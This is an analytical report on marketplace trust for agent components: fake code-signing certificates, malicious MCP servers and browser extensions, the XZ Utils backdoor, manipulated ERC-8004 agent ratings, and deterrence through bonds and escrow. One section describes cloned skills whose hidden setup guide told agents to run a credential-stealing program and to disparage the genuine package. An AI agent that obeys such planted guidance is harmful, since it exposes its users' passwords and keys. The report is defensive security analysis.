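Criminals also buy established reputations. A code-signing certificate links a Windows program to a publisher whose identity a certificate authority has checked. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter warns users about programs signed with an unfamiliar certificate until enough people have installed software signed with that certificate and had no trouble.

*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon et al., 2018) studied four sellers who dominated the black market for these certificates. One charged $400 for a new certificate and $800 for one that already had a good SmartScreen reputation. Another told customers that earning that reputation took 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software. At that rate, the first seller's $400 premium works out to 13 to 20 cents per installation. The second seller sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150 over 104 days in 2017.

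A criminal who expects to make $10,000 from one piece of malware can afford to lose an $800 certificate each time, so the certificate works like a low restart cost. The sellers did not seem worried that certificate authorities would revoke abused certificates, and often said that revocation "takes ages".

The trade has since moved towards signing services. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had been signing other criminals' malware since at least May 2025, charging $5,000 to $9,000. Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand certificates from Microsoft's signing service, very likely with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours, so the group needed a steady supply of identities rather than a long record under any one of them.

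In May 2026 Microsoft seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the group then tried to move its customers to another code-signing service.

### Trust built up and then used

In other cases, the publisher who earned the trust also abused it, or at least appeared to.

The tool server postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. Its publisher uploaded it to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The Hacker News (2025) called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. The security firm Koi noticed the change and contacted the publisher, who did not reply but deleted the package. Copies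 already installed continued to forward email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious on 26 September.

Koi emphasises that fifteen clean versions came first, and that the developer appeared to use a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. But the clean versions covered only two days. Most of the package's credibility probably came from its name and code, which the publisher had copied from Postmark's official server. Postmark says it was not involved. Koi estimates that the package exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this is a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week, and npm shows 1,643 downloads in all. If the developer's name was real, the risk of losing a career did not prevent the theft.

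The group that researchers call ShadyPanda waited far longer. Five of its browser extensions, including Clean Master, worked normally from 2018 until an update in mid-2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*. After the update, they checked every hour for new code to run and recorded the websites that their 300,000 users visited. Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware* reports that another five extensions, with four million users, were still sending browsing data to servers in China on 1 December 2025.

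Cybersecurity Help's *ShadyPanda malware operation infects millions through browser extensions* counts 145 extensions in all and dates the group's first misconduct to 2023. The five older extensions therefore kept their users for about a year after others from the same group had turned malicious. The comparison between keeping a name and restarting would predict this, since a publisher loses little from misconduct that does not affect the rest of its business.

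The most elaborate case is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in many Linux systems. A single volunteer had maintained it since 2009. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, trace the activity of a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who first appeared on 29 October 2021. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Other accounts, probably fake, pressured the maintainer on the project's mailing list. Jia Tan received permission to change the code in 2022 and did most of the maintenance in 2023.

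In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. Part of the mechanism was only in the packages that Linux distributions download, not in the public source code, where other developers might have seen it. The backdoor let whoever held a secret key into computers through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. It affected systems such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, as *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) explains.

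On 28 March 2024, a Microsoft developer working on a database noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and found the cause. Przymus and Durieux credit this early, partly lucky discovery with preventing widespread harm. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), so the attack could have reached much further.

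| Case | Good conduct before the attack | Reach | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 2 days | 1,643 downloads | 9 days or less |
| QuickLens | 4 months, including 16 days under the new owner | 7,000 users | 6 weeks or less |
| Clean Master and four other extensions | about 6 years | 300,000 users | about 17 months |
| XZ Utils | over 2 years | nearly 30,000 dependent packages | 4 to 8 weeks |

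These four cases show that a publisher can attack its users after a long record of good conduct. They cannot show how often this happens, especially since they include only attackers who were found out. Some of these publishers may have given in to temptation as their components grew, as in the model. Jia Tan almost certainly planned the attack from early on, and for such an attacker good conduct is part of the cost of the attack. If a skilled programmer costs $150,000 a year, two years and three months of full-time work would cost about $340,000. That is too much for a petty thief, but an organisation that wanted access to a large share of the world's Linux servers could easily afford it.

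## Ratings, download counts and badges that can be faked

Jia Tan earned trust with two years of real work. Most attackers can gain it faster, because marketplaces reduce a publisher's record to a star rating, a download count or a badge, and these are often easy to fake.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, give four conditions that a reputation score has to meet before anyone can rely on it:

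- All the ratings behind the score measure the same thing on the same scale.
- No single rater or small group of raters can move the score very far.
- Every rating comes from a real transaction between the rater and the party they rate.
- Faking the score costs more than the faker could gain from it.

A score that fails these conditions weakens the deterrent effect of future business (V), because a publisher who can fake a new good name for a few dollars loses little with the old one. Rivals can also buy bad ratings for an honest publisher. Suppose a publisher has a V of $40,000, a thief has a 25% chance of losing it, and an honest publisher has a 10% chance of losing it to fake complaints. Honesty then lowers the chance of loss by only 15 percentage points, so reputation deters thefts of up to $6,000 instead of $10,000. If q is the chance that an honest publisher loses its business anyway,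 the condition becomes

G < (p − q) × V

### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents' identities and feedback about them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. An agent can use it to look up a stranger's agent before doing business with it. Entries can also point to tool servers, so the records cover some agent components too.

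The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token, and since feedback is attached to its number, a buyer also gets the agent's record, much as buyers of browser extensions got the extensions' users.

The reputation registry lets any account except those of the agent's owner and operators post a number about the agent, with optional labels and a link to supporting evidence. Readers request an average and choose which reviewers and labels to include, so there is no official score. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on the main networks when Xiong and colleagues did their study.

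The designers knew that people might post fake reviews. A draft of the standard on Ethereum's website limits scores to between 0 and 100 and requires an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The designers concede that attackers could still inflate the reputation of fake agents, and they expect other companies to build services that work out which reviewers to trust. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied have neither restriction, and the researchers found that such services had yet to emerge.

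### What the register contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating made up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and on two other blockchains that host the standard, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
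| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the 173,473 registered agents appear to be working products. On Ethereum, 53% had no descriptive file, and on Base 37% had none. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 entries, almost all on BSC. Even the small shares of agents with a service may be too high, because they include any service an owner declared, whether or not it worked.

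Some of the bulk registration was innocent. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

### Four failed conditions

Reviewers used the number field for different kinds of values. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" mix five-point and 100-point scales. On Base, 730 entries record an agent's revenue, typically about 1,600. An agent with nine ratings of 90 and one revenue entry of 1,600 would have an average score of 241.

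A single reviewer can also set the average to almost any value, because the registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target T, the reviewer posts

(n + 1) × T − n × m

If an agent has ten ratings that average 60, one rating of 390 would raise its average to 90, since 11 × 90 − 10 × 60 = 390. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

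Capping ratings at 100 would make this harder. The attacker would then need n × (T − m) / (100 − T) top ratings, which is 30 in the example. But most agents have only a handful of ratings. Even with the cap, one extra top rating would lift the median agent to 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, would need five or fewer.

Most ratings also have no visible connection to a transaction. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues then checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid for anything through x402, a standard that lets programs pay each other over the web. Only 6.2% had ever sent anyone the type of payment that x402 uses.

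Posting a rating costs only the network's transaction fee, so the median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 on Base was about a quarter of a cent. Agents there that had received payments had a median income of $0.70, 259 times as much, though a manipulator would not capture all of that income. Because the sums were so small, the people who posted tens of thousands of ratings were probably not after this income. Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether fake scores had caused anyone to lose money.

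### Flagging reviewers, and how it can go wrong

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the network's currency to pay its fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding led back to the same source as one coordinated group. They also linked groups across blockchains when the same address had funded both.

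This method can flag innocent people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from the same few accounts, so two strangers who use it could look like one person. So could two customers of a company that pays its customers' first fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but exchanges can also pay out from ordinary accounts. The researchers do not discuss exchanges or estimate an error rate.

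The method can also miss attackers who fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 made no further transactions.

The reviewers' behaviour supports many of the flags. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, 74% of that blockchain's total. Of these, 73% gave a score of exactly 70, and 6,295 arrived within 24 hours. Most BSC ratings would therefore be suspect even if every other flag were wrong.

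The evidence for Ethereum is weaker, since flagged reviewers wrote less than half of the ratings there. But they seem to have chosen their targets more carefully. Among agents with a declared service and ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points. For agents with both kinds of ratings on BSC, flagged ratings lowered the median score by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. The flagged ratings on those two chains look more like automated filler than promotion.

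### Cloned skills

Marketplaces without a blockchain have similar problems. The skills that TechRadar described were clones of those for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how the clones gained their following on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

On 2 July 2026, someone using the name karli-paperclip registered a look-alike domain, set up a GitHub organisation with a name similar to Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it. The cloned skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, when one of them already had 2,264 installs. They were still exact copies of the originals, so anyone who read or tried them would have found nothing wrong.

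On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and told the agent to open the guide only when Paperclip needed installing. The guide told the agent to download and run a program that searched for passwords and access keys. It also called the attacker's copy the "only supported" way to install Paperclip and warned against the genuine package. The attacker wrote this fake endorsement for the agent, and the user might never have seen it.

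That day the clones reached eighth place on the registry's list of trending skills, with 46,600 installs across six skills. They stayed up for another three weeks. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the counters showed more than 1.7 million installs.

That figure adds up Vercel's install counts for every skill in the family, so it counts a user who installed more than one skill more than once. Several skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, as one would expect if users often installed the whole set. Zenity does not know how many people the attack affected.

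The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills had more time to collect installs, partly because they were clean at first. More such attacks may follow, since TechRadar reports that Zenity also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty, apparently for later use.

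### Borrowed names

Other attackers copy well-known editor extensions. Cursor, Windsurf and several other code editors get their extensions from Open VSX, a public alternative to Microsoft's marketplace. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* describes copies that sent information about developers and their build systems to outsiders. Some listings claimed that this data stayed on the user's machine. The researchers found no theft of passwords or source code in the packages they analysed.

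Pluto Security (2026) found copies of extensions, published by an unrelated account, that listed the genuine project's code repository as their source. A user who followed the link would find a real project with a real history. According to RiskyPlugins' *Count Dooku*, Open VSX checks publishers' identities less strictly than Microsoft does, and one attacker used at least 25 disposable publisher names. RiskyPlugins' own scoring tool initially rated many of the copies as low risk because they were working versions of useful extensions.

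Attackers may also benefit from unintended recommendations. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* explains that several AI code editors suggested extensions whose names nobody had claimed on Open VSX. Koi registered some of these names before an attacker could and uploaded empty extensions. One received more than 500 installs, even though it had no icon and its description identified it as a placeholder.

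A fake can even appear under the genuine name. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the user's computer and sent out details about the machine. Cursor believes errors in the code would have stopped the attacker from logging in to most machines.

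*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports Cursor's later finding that the attacker had used a stolen credential, not a look-alike account, to place the copies directly on the servers that deliver extensions. Anyone who checked the publisher's name would have seen Anthropic, whose good reputation made the attack more effective.

### Bought popularity

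Download counts are easy to inflate because a program can download the same file repeatedly. Koi's *When Both Marketplaces Fall* describes a group of malicious extensions with 2.7 million downloads on Microsoft's VS Code marketplace and more than 200,000 on Open VSX. The attacker impersonated well-known cryptocurrency figures, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Many of the downloads were fake, but Koi estimates that thousands of developers installed the extensions.

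GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks, can also be faked. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) studies 18,617 code repositories and about 301,000 accounts involved in campaigns to add fake stars. Many agent components come from GitHub, and some registries have their own stars. Most listings on ClawHub have no stars, so a few bought ones would make a skill look better established than most.

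Snyk's *Cursor IDE malware extension compromise in USD500K crypto heist* describes a fake extension for Solidity, a language for writing smart contracts, that appeared in Cursor's search results and led to the theft of $500,000 in cryptocurrency. A thief who expects that much could spend thousands of dollars on fake popularity to get a good placement and still make a large profit.

### Better averages

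A marketplace can easily improve its ratings by changing how it calculates scores. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label, a median or trimmed average, and a limit on how much each reviewer can contribute to a score. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

If the score is a median, one extreme rating has little effect, and to outvote honest users, an attacker needs roughly as many ratings as they have given. But accounts are cheap to create. Outvoting 50 honest reviewers on Base would take about 50 ratings, or 14 cents in fees at the median price, plus the work of setting up the accounts. These rules place no burden on honest newcomers, but they give little protection to a newcomer with only two or three ratings.

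### Feedback only from paying users

A marketplace can limit ratings to people who have bought the product. An attacker can get around this by buying their own product, and most of the money comes back to them. If a skill sells for $5 and the marketplace keeps 15%, each fake rating costs 75 cents, and 100 of them cost $75. If buyers pay sellers directly, as they can with the x402 payment protocol, the attacker loses only the transaction fees.

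The marketplace also has to verify payments itself, because ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof of payment but does not check it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues suggest checking that the reviewer paid the agent's registered account before posting the rating, and giving more weight to reviewers who have paid more. Weighting by payment would make self-dealing more expensive only where each payment carries a percentage fee.

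The rule is harder on honest newcomers. They have to attract their first paying customers without any ratings, and if half of buyers leave feedback, as on eBay, 100 ratings require 200 sales. Authors of free components could not receive ratings at all. The rule also would not have helped much against the cloned Paperclip skills, because their early users could have sincerely praised them.

### Giving trusted raters more weight

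Another approach is to count a rating for more when the rater has a good reputation. The best-known method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. The operator picks a few accounts to trust from the start. Each account's standing then depends on the standing of those who praise it:

standing of A = 0.9 × (standing that raters pass to A) + 0.1 × (A's starting share)

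Each rater passes on its standing in proportion to its praise, so a rater who gives A a tenth of its praise also gives A a tenth of its standing. Only the accounts that the operator picked have a starting share above zero. The operator can change the 0.1 setting. A computer repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

Suppose an attacker creates many accounts that praise only each other. Let x be the standing they receive from outsiders and T their combined standing. Then T = 0.9 × (T + x), which gives T = 9x, however many accounts there are. If no outsider praises them, x and T are both zero. If a reviewer with 1% of all standing gives one of them a tenth of its praise, x is 0.1% and T is 0.9%.

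Creating more accounts therefore doesn't help an attacker, but praise from a respected reviewer does. The attacker can get it by bribing the reviewer, taking over their account or publishing something useful for a while. The group's accounts also keep passing the standing they receive among themselves, so the group ends up with nine times as much as outsiders gave it.

Honest newcomers start with no standing too, so their ratings don't count. Their work earns them none until someone with standing notices it. The system also depends heavily on which accounts the operator trusts at the start, because all standing ultimately comes from them.

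### Checking identities

If reviewers and publishers have to prove who they are, an attacker needs a separate identity for each account. Kozák and colleagues found one black-market seller charging $400 for a new code-signing certificate, and at that price 100 verified identities would cost $40,000. Identities good enough to open a reviewer's account may be much cheaper. A cost of $40,000 would deter a petty thief, but someone expecting to steal $500,000 could afford it.

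An honest newcomer may need only a passport and a few minutes to pass an identity check. But the check excludes people without suitable documents, and it excludes people with good reasons to stay anonymous unless the marketplace uses something like Friedman and Resnick's blind signatures.

Identity checks on publishers also need to establish whether the publisher is connected to the project whose name they use. Verifying that karli-paperclip was a real person would not have shown users that this person had no connection to Paperclip. A domain check would not have helped either, because the attacker owned the look-alike domain. The marketplace would have had to ask the real Paperclip project, which takes more work and is difficult for small projects that nobody at the marketplace knows.

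### Weighting raters by money

Some systems give participants influence in proportion to the money they stake. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, a survey of systems in which agents trade with one another, cites Kleros, a dispute-resolution service that selects jurors this way. Someone who stakes $1,000 has the same total chance of selection whether the money is in one account or split among a thousand.

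A marketplace could weight each rating by the money its reviewer stakes. Fake accounts would then bring no advantage, but a wealthy attacker could still outvote everyone else, and a newcomer without savings would have little say. If reviewers always got their stake back, lying would cost them only the temporary use of the money, so Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers forfeit their stake when someone successfully disputes their rating.

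## Bonds: money a publisher forfeits for misconduct

A deposit gives a publisher something to lose even if it has no reputation, and so no future business at stake. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) discusses this idea for officials who might take bribes. A government can pay such officials extra, so that they have more to lose if dismissed, and recover the cost by charging them a fee when they join. The fee works like a deposit because officials earn it back only by staying honest, and the government doesn't need to know anything about their past.

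### The smallest sufficient bond

Solving the deterrence rule for the bond gives

B > G / p − V − D

For the publisher of the bookkeeping skill, that is $15,000 / 0.25 − $40,000 − $10,000 = $10,000, as before.

A newcomer has no V or D to subtract. Suppose 2,000 people install a newcomer's skill, each installation is worth $50 to a thief, and the marketplace can catch the publisher and prove the theft half the time. G is 2,000 × $50 = $100,000, so the bond has to exceed $100,000 / 0.5 = $200,000. If the publisher could otherwise earn 5% on the $200,000, the bond costs $10,000 a year, or $5 per installation.

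Under Shapiro's formula, deterring the same theft through reputation would take a premium of r × G / p, which is also $10,000 a year. But the publisher would first have to build a business that earns that premium, while a bond protects users from the first day. A bond also deters a publisher who is about to quit and no longer cares about future sales.

The bond may have to be larger when each loss has its own p. If customers of the bookkeeping skill would hear of 25% of thefts, the marketplace could prove 10% and victims could win damages for 5%, the bond would have to cover what the other two losses leave over:

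($15,000 − 0.25 × $40,000 − 0.05 × $10,000) / 0.10 = $45,000

That is four and a half times the earlier figure.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) derives the same formula for employees who might steal or slack. If cheating is worth 1 to a worker whose pay is no better than elsewhere, the deposit must be at least 1/p. Any extra pay reduces the deposit dollar for dollar, as V does here. Taken literally, the model implies that employers should demand large deposits and spend nothing on monitoring, but in reality they rarely ask for deposits and spend heavily on supervision. Dickens and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments hurt morale. Restrictions on penalty clauses could also affect marketplaces, since a bond of G/p is deliberately larger than the sum stolen.

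### Stakes that grow with the business

A fixed bond becomes too small as a publisher gains users. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the stake is therefore a share, s, of the volume of business, v, that an agent handles. The stake lowers the gain from theft from θ × v to (θ − s) × v, where θ is the gain without a stake as a share of volume. It also makes honest work more expensive, because the agent gives up a × s × v in each period, where a is what a dollar could have earned elsewhere.

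For an agent with the best possible reputation, and leaving aside spending on quality, theft brings no immediate gain over honest work once

s ≥ (θ − f − restart cost) / (1 − a)

At the paper's baseline, this is 0.59 / (1 − a), or about 0.61 if a is 0.03. An agent handling the maximum volume, say $10,000 per period, would need about $6,100 at stake. Agents with less business need a smaller share, because the fixed restart cost matters more to them.

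This threshold doesn't count future business, so it would deter even an agent that planned to quit tomorrow. A much smaller stake is enough to deter an agent that values future business. With a β of 0.90, larger agents would steal if they had no stake, but under the slow-change formula, a stake of about 8% of volume is enough to make honesty the better choice at every level of reputation.

Both figures assume that a thief always forfeits the stake. If the marketplace could prove only half of all thefts, the 0.61 would rise to 0.59 / (0.5 − 0.03), or about 1.26 times the volume.

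A larger stake can also make theft more tempting. Suppose that locking up a dollar costs an honest agent 7.5 cents per period and that β is 0.95. The agent's total cost in today's money is 0.075 / (1 − 0.95) = $1.50, while a thief forfeits just the dollar. Raising the stake therefore hurts the honest agent more than the thief. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputations change very slowly, this effect never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as the fees exceed the cost of the locked money. They leave larger stakes to future work.

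Honest agents also spend less on quality when the stake is larger, because each new customer brings in less profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on the deposit would also help because it lowers a without reducing what a thief forfeits.

### From deposit to payout

A marketplace could handle a bond like this:

1. The publisher deposits $200,000 and accepts a written definition of misconduct, such as sending passwords to an undisclosed address. The marketplace keeps a copy of every version.
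2. A security researcher finds that version 2.3 copies passwords, and files a complaint. The marketplace freezes the deposit.
3. Both sides submit evidence. The researcher may offer the code and a recording of its network traffic. The publisher may reply that someone else took over the account.
4. A person, a committee or a program rules on the complaint.
5. If the complaint succeeds, the publisher forfeits some or all of the deposit and cannot publish again without restoring it.
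6. The marketplace divides the money among the victims.

On a blockchain, a smart contract can carry out the forfeiture automatically. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) argues that this makes the threat credible, because a human enforcer might be better off letting the matter go. In its model, a provider that fails a check loses a fixed fraction of its stake. If that fraction is one half, the publisher in the example needs a deposit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

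Evidence is easier to find for some components than for others. Anyone can examine a skill that runs on the user's computer, but the publisher of a remote server controls both the code and the logs. Existing records of agents' work may not help much either. *SoK*, the October 2026 survey of decentralized agent economies, examined 219 feedback documents from ERC-8004, the public register of agents. None contained an identifier for the task or job in the fields the survey checked.

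The bond may also be too small to compensate everyone. If all 2,000 users claim, each gets $100. A stolen password that sells for $50 could easily cost its owner $300, in which case the bond covers a third of the harm. Because the formula bases the bond on the thief's gain rather than the victims' losses, a bond large enough to deter theft may still leave most of the losses uncompensated.

### Thefts discovered after the money is gone

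When a publisher leaves the market and asks for its deposit back, the marketplace has to hold the money for a while. Otherwise, a publisher could steal, request the deposit the same day and get it back before anyone noticed the theft.

The table shows how long a bond might need to stay in place if a theft has a 10% chance of being discovered in each month afterwards. It assumes that the thief gains $100,000 and has nothing to lose except the bond.

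| Waiting period | Chance of discovery in time | Smallest sufficient bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| 6 months | 47% | $213,000 |
| 1 year | 72% | $139,000 |
| 2 years | 92% | $109,000 |

Making publishers wait longer to get their bonds back allows the bonds to be smaller, but honest publishers have to wait too. At 5% interest, a publisher who left a scheme with a two-year wait would forgo about $11,000 in interest. Even a one-year wait would have been too short for Clean Master and its related browser extensions, whose malicious update went unnoticed for about 17 months.

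### What agent platforms have built

ERC-8004 includes a validation registry, where independent validators can record verdicts on an agent's work. According to Ethereum's draft, the agent's owner submits a request that names a validator and links to the inputs and outputs. The validator replies with a number from 0 to 100 and may update it later. A validator could be a group that stakes money and repeats the computation, or a program that checks a mathematical proof.

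The registry holds no deposits, and the draft leaves penalties to whatever scheme the validator uses. The draft also lets the owner choose both the validator and the work to check, so a publisher who steals passwords is unlikely to request a check that would reveal the theft. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry on the main networks of Ethereum, BSC or Base by 13 May 2026.

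Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose *ERC-8183*, a standard for holding payments in escrow. A client who hires an agent locks the fee in a smart contract and names an evaluator. When the provider submits the work, the evaluator either approves it, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing by the deadline, the client can get the money back. The draft has no appeals process, and rejection and expiry are final.

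Escrow protects the client's payment, but the provider risks only the fee. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet for $20 and copies the client's passwords at the same time would still collect the fee if the spreadsheet looked right. Escrow therefore doesn't serve as a bond against theft. Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for evaluators on high-value jobs, but the standard doesn't require either.

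Some developers have begun to add stakes. In the forum discussion *ERC-8183* (2026), one team reported in April that its evaluator had staked 100 units of a token on a test network. In its first live evaluation, the evaluator gave a provider's work a score of 58 and rejected it.

*SoK* tested the escrow contract on tasks with checkable answers, in which the provider had to compute a document's digital fingerprint. The tests simulated dishonest, mistaken and silent evaluators. When payment depended only on the evaluator's decision, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of 16 correct ones. Adding an automatic check stopped every wrong payment, but the contract still paid for only 8 correct submissions because the evaluator could refuse to run the check. When providers could run it themselves, the contract paid for all 16 correct submissions.

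These results are encouraging for work that a program can check, such as whether two fingerprints match. A program usually can't determine whether there was a good reason for a skill to open a password file.

### The price of a ruling

A publisher facing a loss of $200,000 would pay almost that much for a favourable ruling. Becker and Stigler's problem therefore recurs, with the judges as the officials who might take bribes.

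According to the *SoK* researchers, the price of bribing an evaluator without a bond is no more than the value of its future work. For a newly created account, that may be close to nothing. If evaluators post bonds, bribing enough of them doesn't pay when each bond satisfies

b > g / (t × c)

Here g is what the briber gains, t is the number of votes needed, and c is the chance that a false vote costs the voter the bond. Suppose g is $200,000, three votes are needed, and c is 20%. Each judge then needs a bond of more than $333,333. If nine votes are needed, each bond falls to $111,111, but the judges' combined deposit is still $1 million, five times that of the publisher they are judging.

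The formula only works if someone can prove that a vote was false. When a ruling is a matter of opinion, c may be so close to zero that no realistic bond is enough. The calculation also assumes that the briber doesn't get the forfeited money back.

Sometimes the publisher is also the judge and needs no bribe. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8183* describes a provider who also controls an evaluator's account under another address. If the client picks that evaluator, the provider can approve its own worthless work and collect the payment, and the record looks normal.

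One alternative is a jury whose members are drawn in proportion to their stake, as at Kleros. Another is an optimistic oracle, which accepts a claim unless somebody posts a bond and disputes it in time. Both depend on honest people taking part and on no one holding too much of the stake. If the jurors' stakes total $2 million, someone who controls more than half may be able to decide a case worth far more than $2 million. An appeal helps only if different people decide it.

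### Honest mistakes and false accusations

Judges may also make honest mistakes, and adding more of them helps less if they tend to make the same ones. The *SoK* researchers use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a group of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. If ρ is 0.5, nine judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 2. AI judges may well share errors, since many are trained on similar data or use the same underlying model.

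The researchers also asked AI models to judge 120 answers, 72 of which human raters had scored as unhelpful. Among eight models that ran locally, the median majority committee wrongly approved 44 or 45 of the 72, whether it had one, three, five or seven members. Shared errors aren't necessarily why larger committees did no better, because five of the models approved more than half of the unhelpful answers on their own. When the researchers passed the judgments to an escrow contract, it carried out all 3,840 decisions, including the wrong ones.

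Innocent publishers also need protection. Wrongful penalties weaken a bond just as they weaken reputation, so the bond has to exceed G / (p − q), where q is now the chance that an innocent publisher forfeits it. With a q of 5%, the bond in the main example rises from $200,000 to about $222,000, and an innocent publisher faces an expected loss of about $11,000. Careless rules can raise q. *SoK* warns that evaluators who are penalized for wrongful approvals but not for wrongful rejections may reject too much.

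Whoever holds the bond has its own reasons to rule against the publisher, and giving the forfeited money to someone else doesn't fully solve this. Dickens and colleagues imagine an employer who must give forfeited deposits to the Red Cross but could still threaten to forfeit a worker's deposit unless the worker accepted lower pay. A marketplace could use the same threat to demand higher fees from publishers. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this problem limits deposits at most employers, but publishers may worry more about a new marketplace with little reputation.

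Requiring complainants to post a deposit would discourage false complaints, but also genuine ones. A victim with an 80% chance of recovering $50 would lose $60 on average by risking a $500 deposit. Researchers could complain on behalf of all victims in return for a share of the bond. That share can't be too large, or a thief could have a friend file the complaint and get part of the money back. With a 10% reward, this would reduce the real penalty on a $200,000 bond to $180,000.

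### Who has forfeited money so far

Ethereum has the longest record among the blockchains considered here. Its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, post a stake and lose part of it if they sign contradictory statements, a penalty called slashing. eth2book's *Part 2* explains that a second penalty follows 18 days after the first. Its size depends on how much stake other validators lost to slashing in the 18 days before and after the offence, so it is small for an isolated mistake but can take the entire stake in a coordinated attack. A marketplace could use a similar rule against a publisher who runs a hundred Sybil identities.

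According to AMBCrypto, fewer than 500 of 1.2 million validators have lost money this way since 2020. This may mean that the threat works, or that few validators had much to gain from cheating.

One of the largest incidents came from carelessness, even though the operators had money at stake. On 10 September 2025, about 40 validators signed contradictory statements, and most of their operators had links to the company Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. AMBCrypto counts 39 and reports that some had moved from another operator and were running in two places at once. Each validator lost about 0.3 ETH, or $1,300.

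Solana, another large blockchain, had no automatic penalty for validators that misbehaved. Helius, a company that provides services for Solana, reported that no validator there had ever lost its stake through slashing. To punish one, the community would have had to agree to restart the network and remove the offender's stake. That threat is less certain than an automatic penalty, and a community seems very unlikely to go to that trouble over one dishonest skill.

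Ethereum's system is also easier to run than a bond for agent components would be. Two contradictory signatures from the same validator prove the offence without anyone having to weigh evidence, whereas the theft of a password leaves no such proof.

### Who can afford a bond

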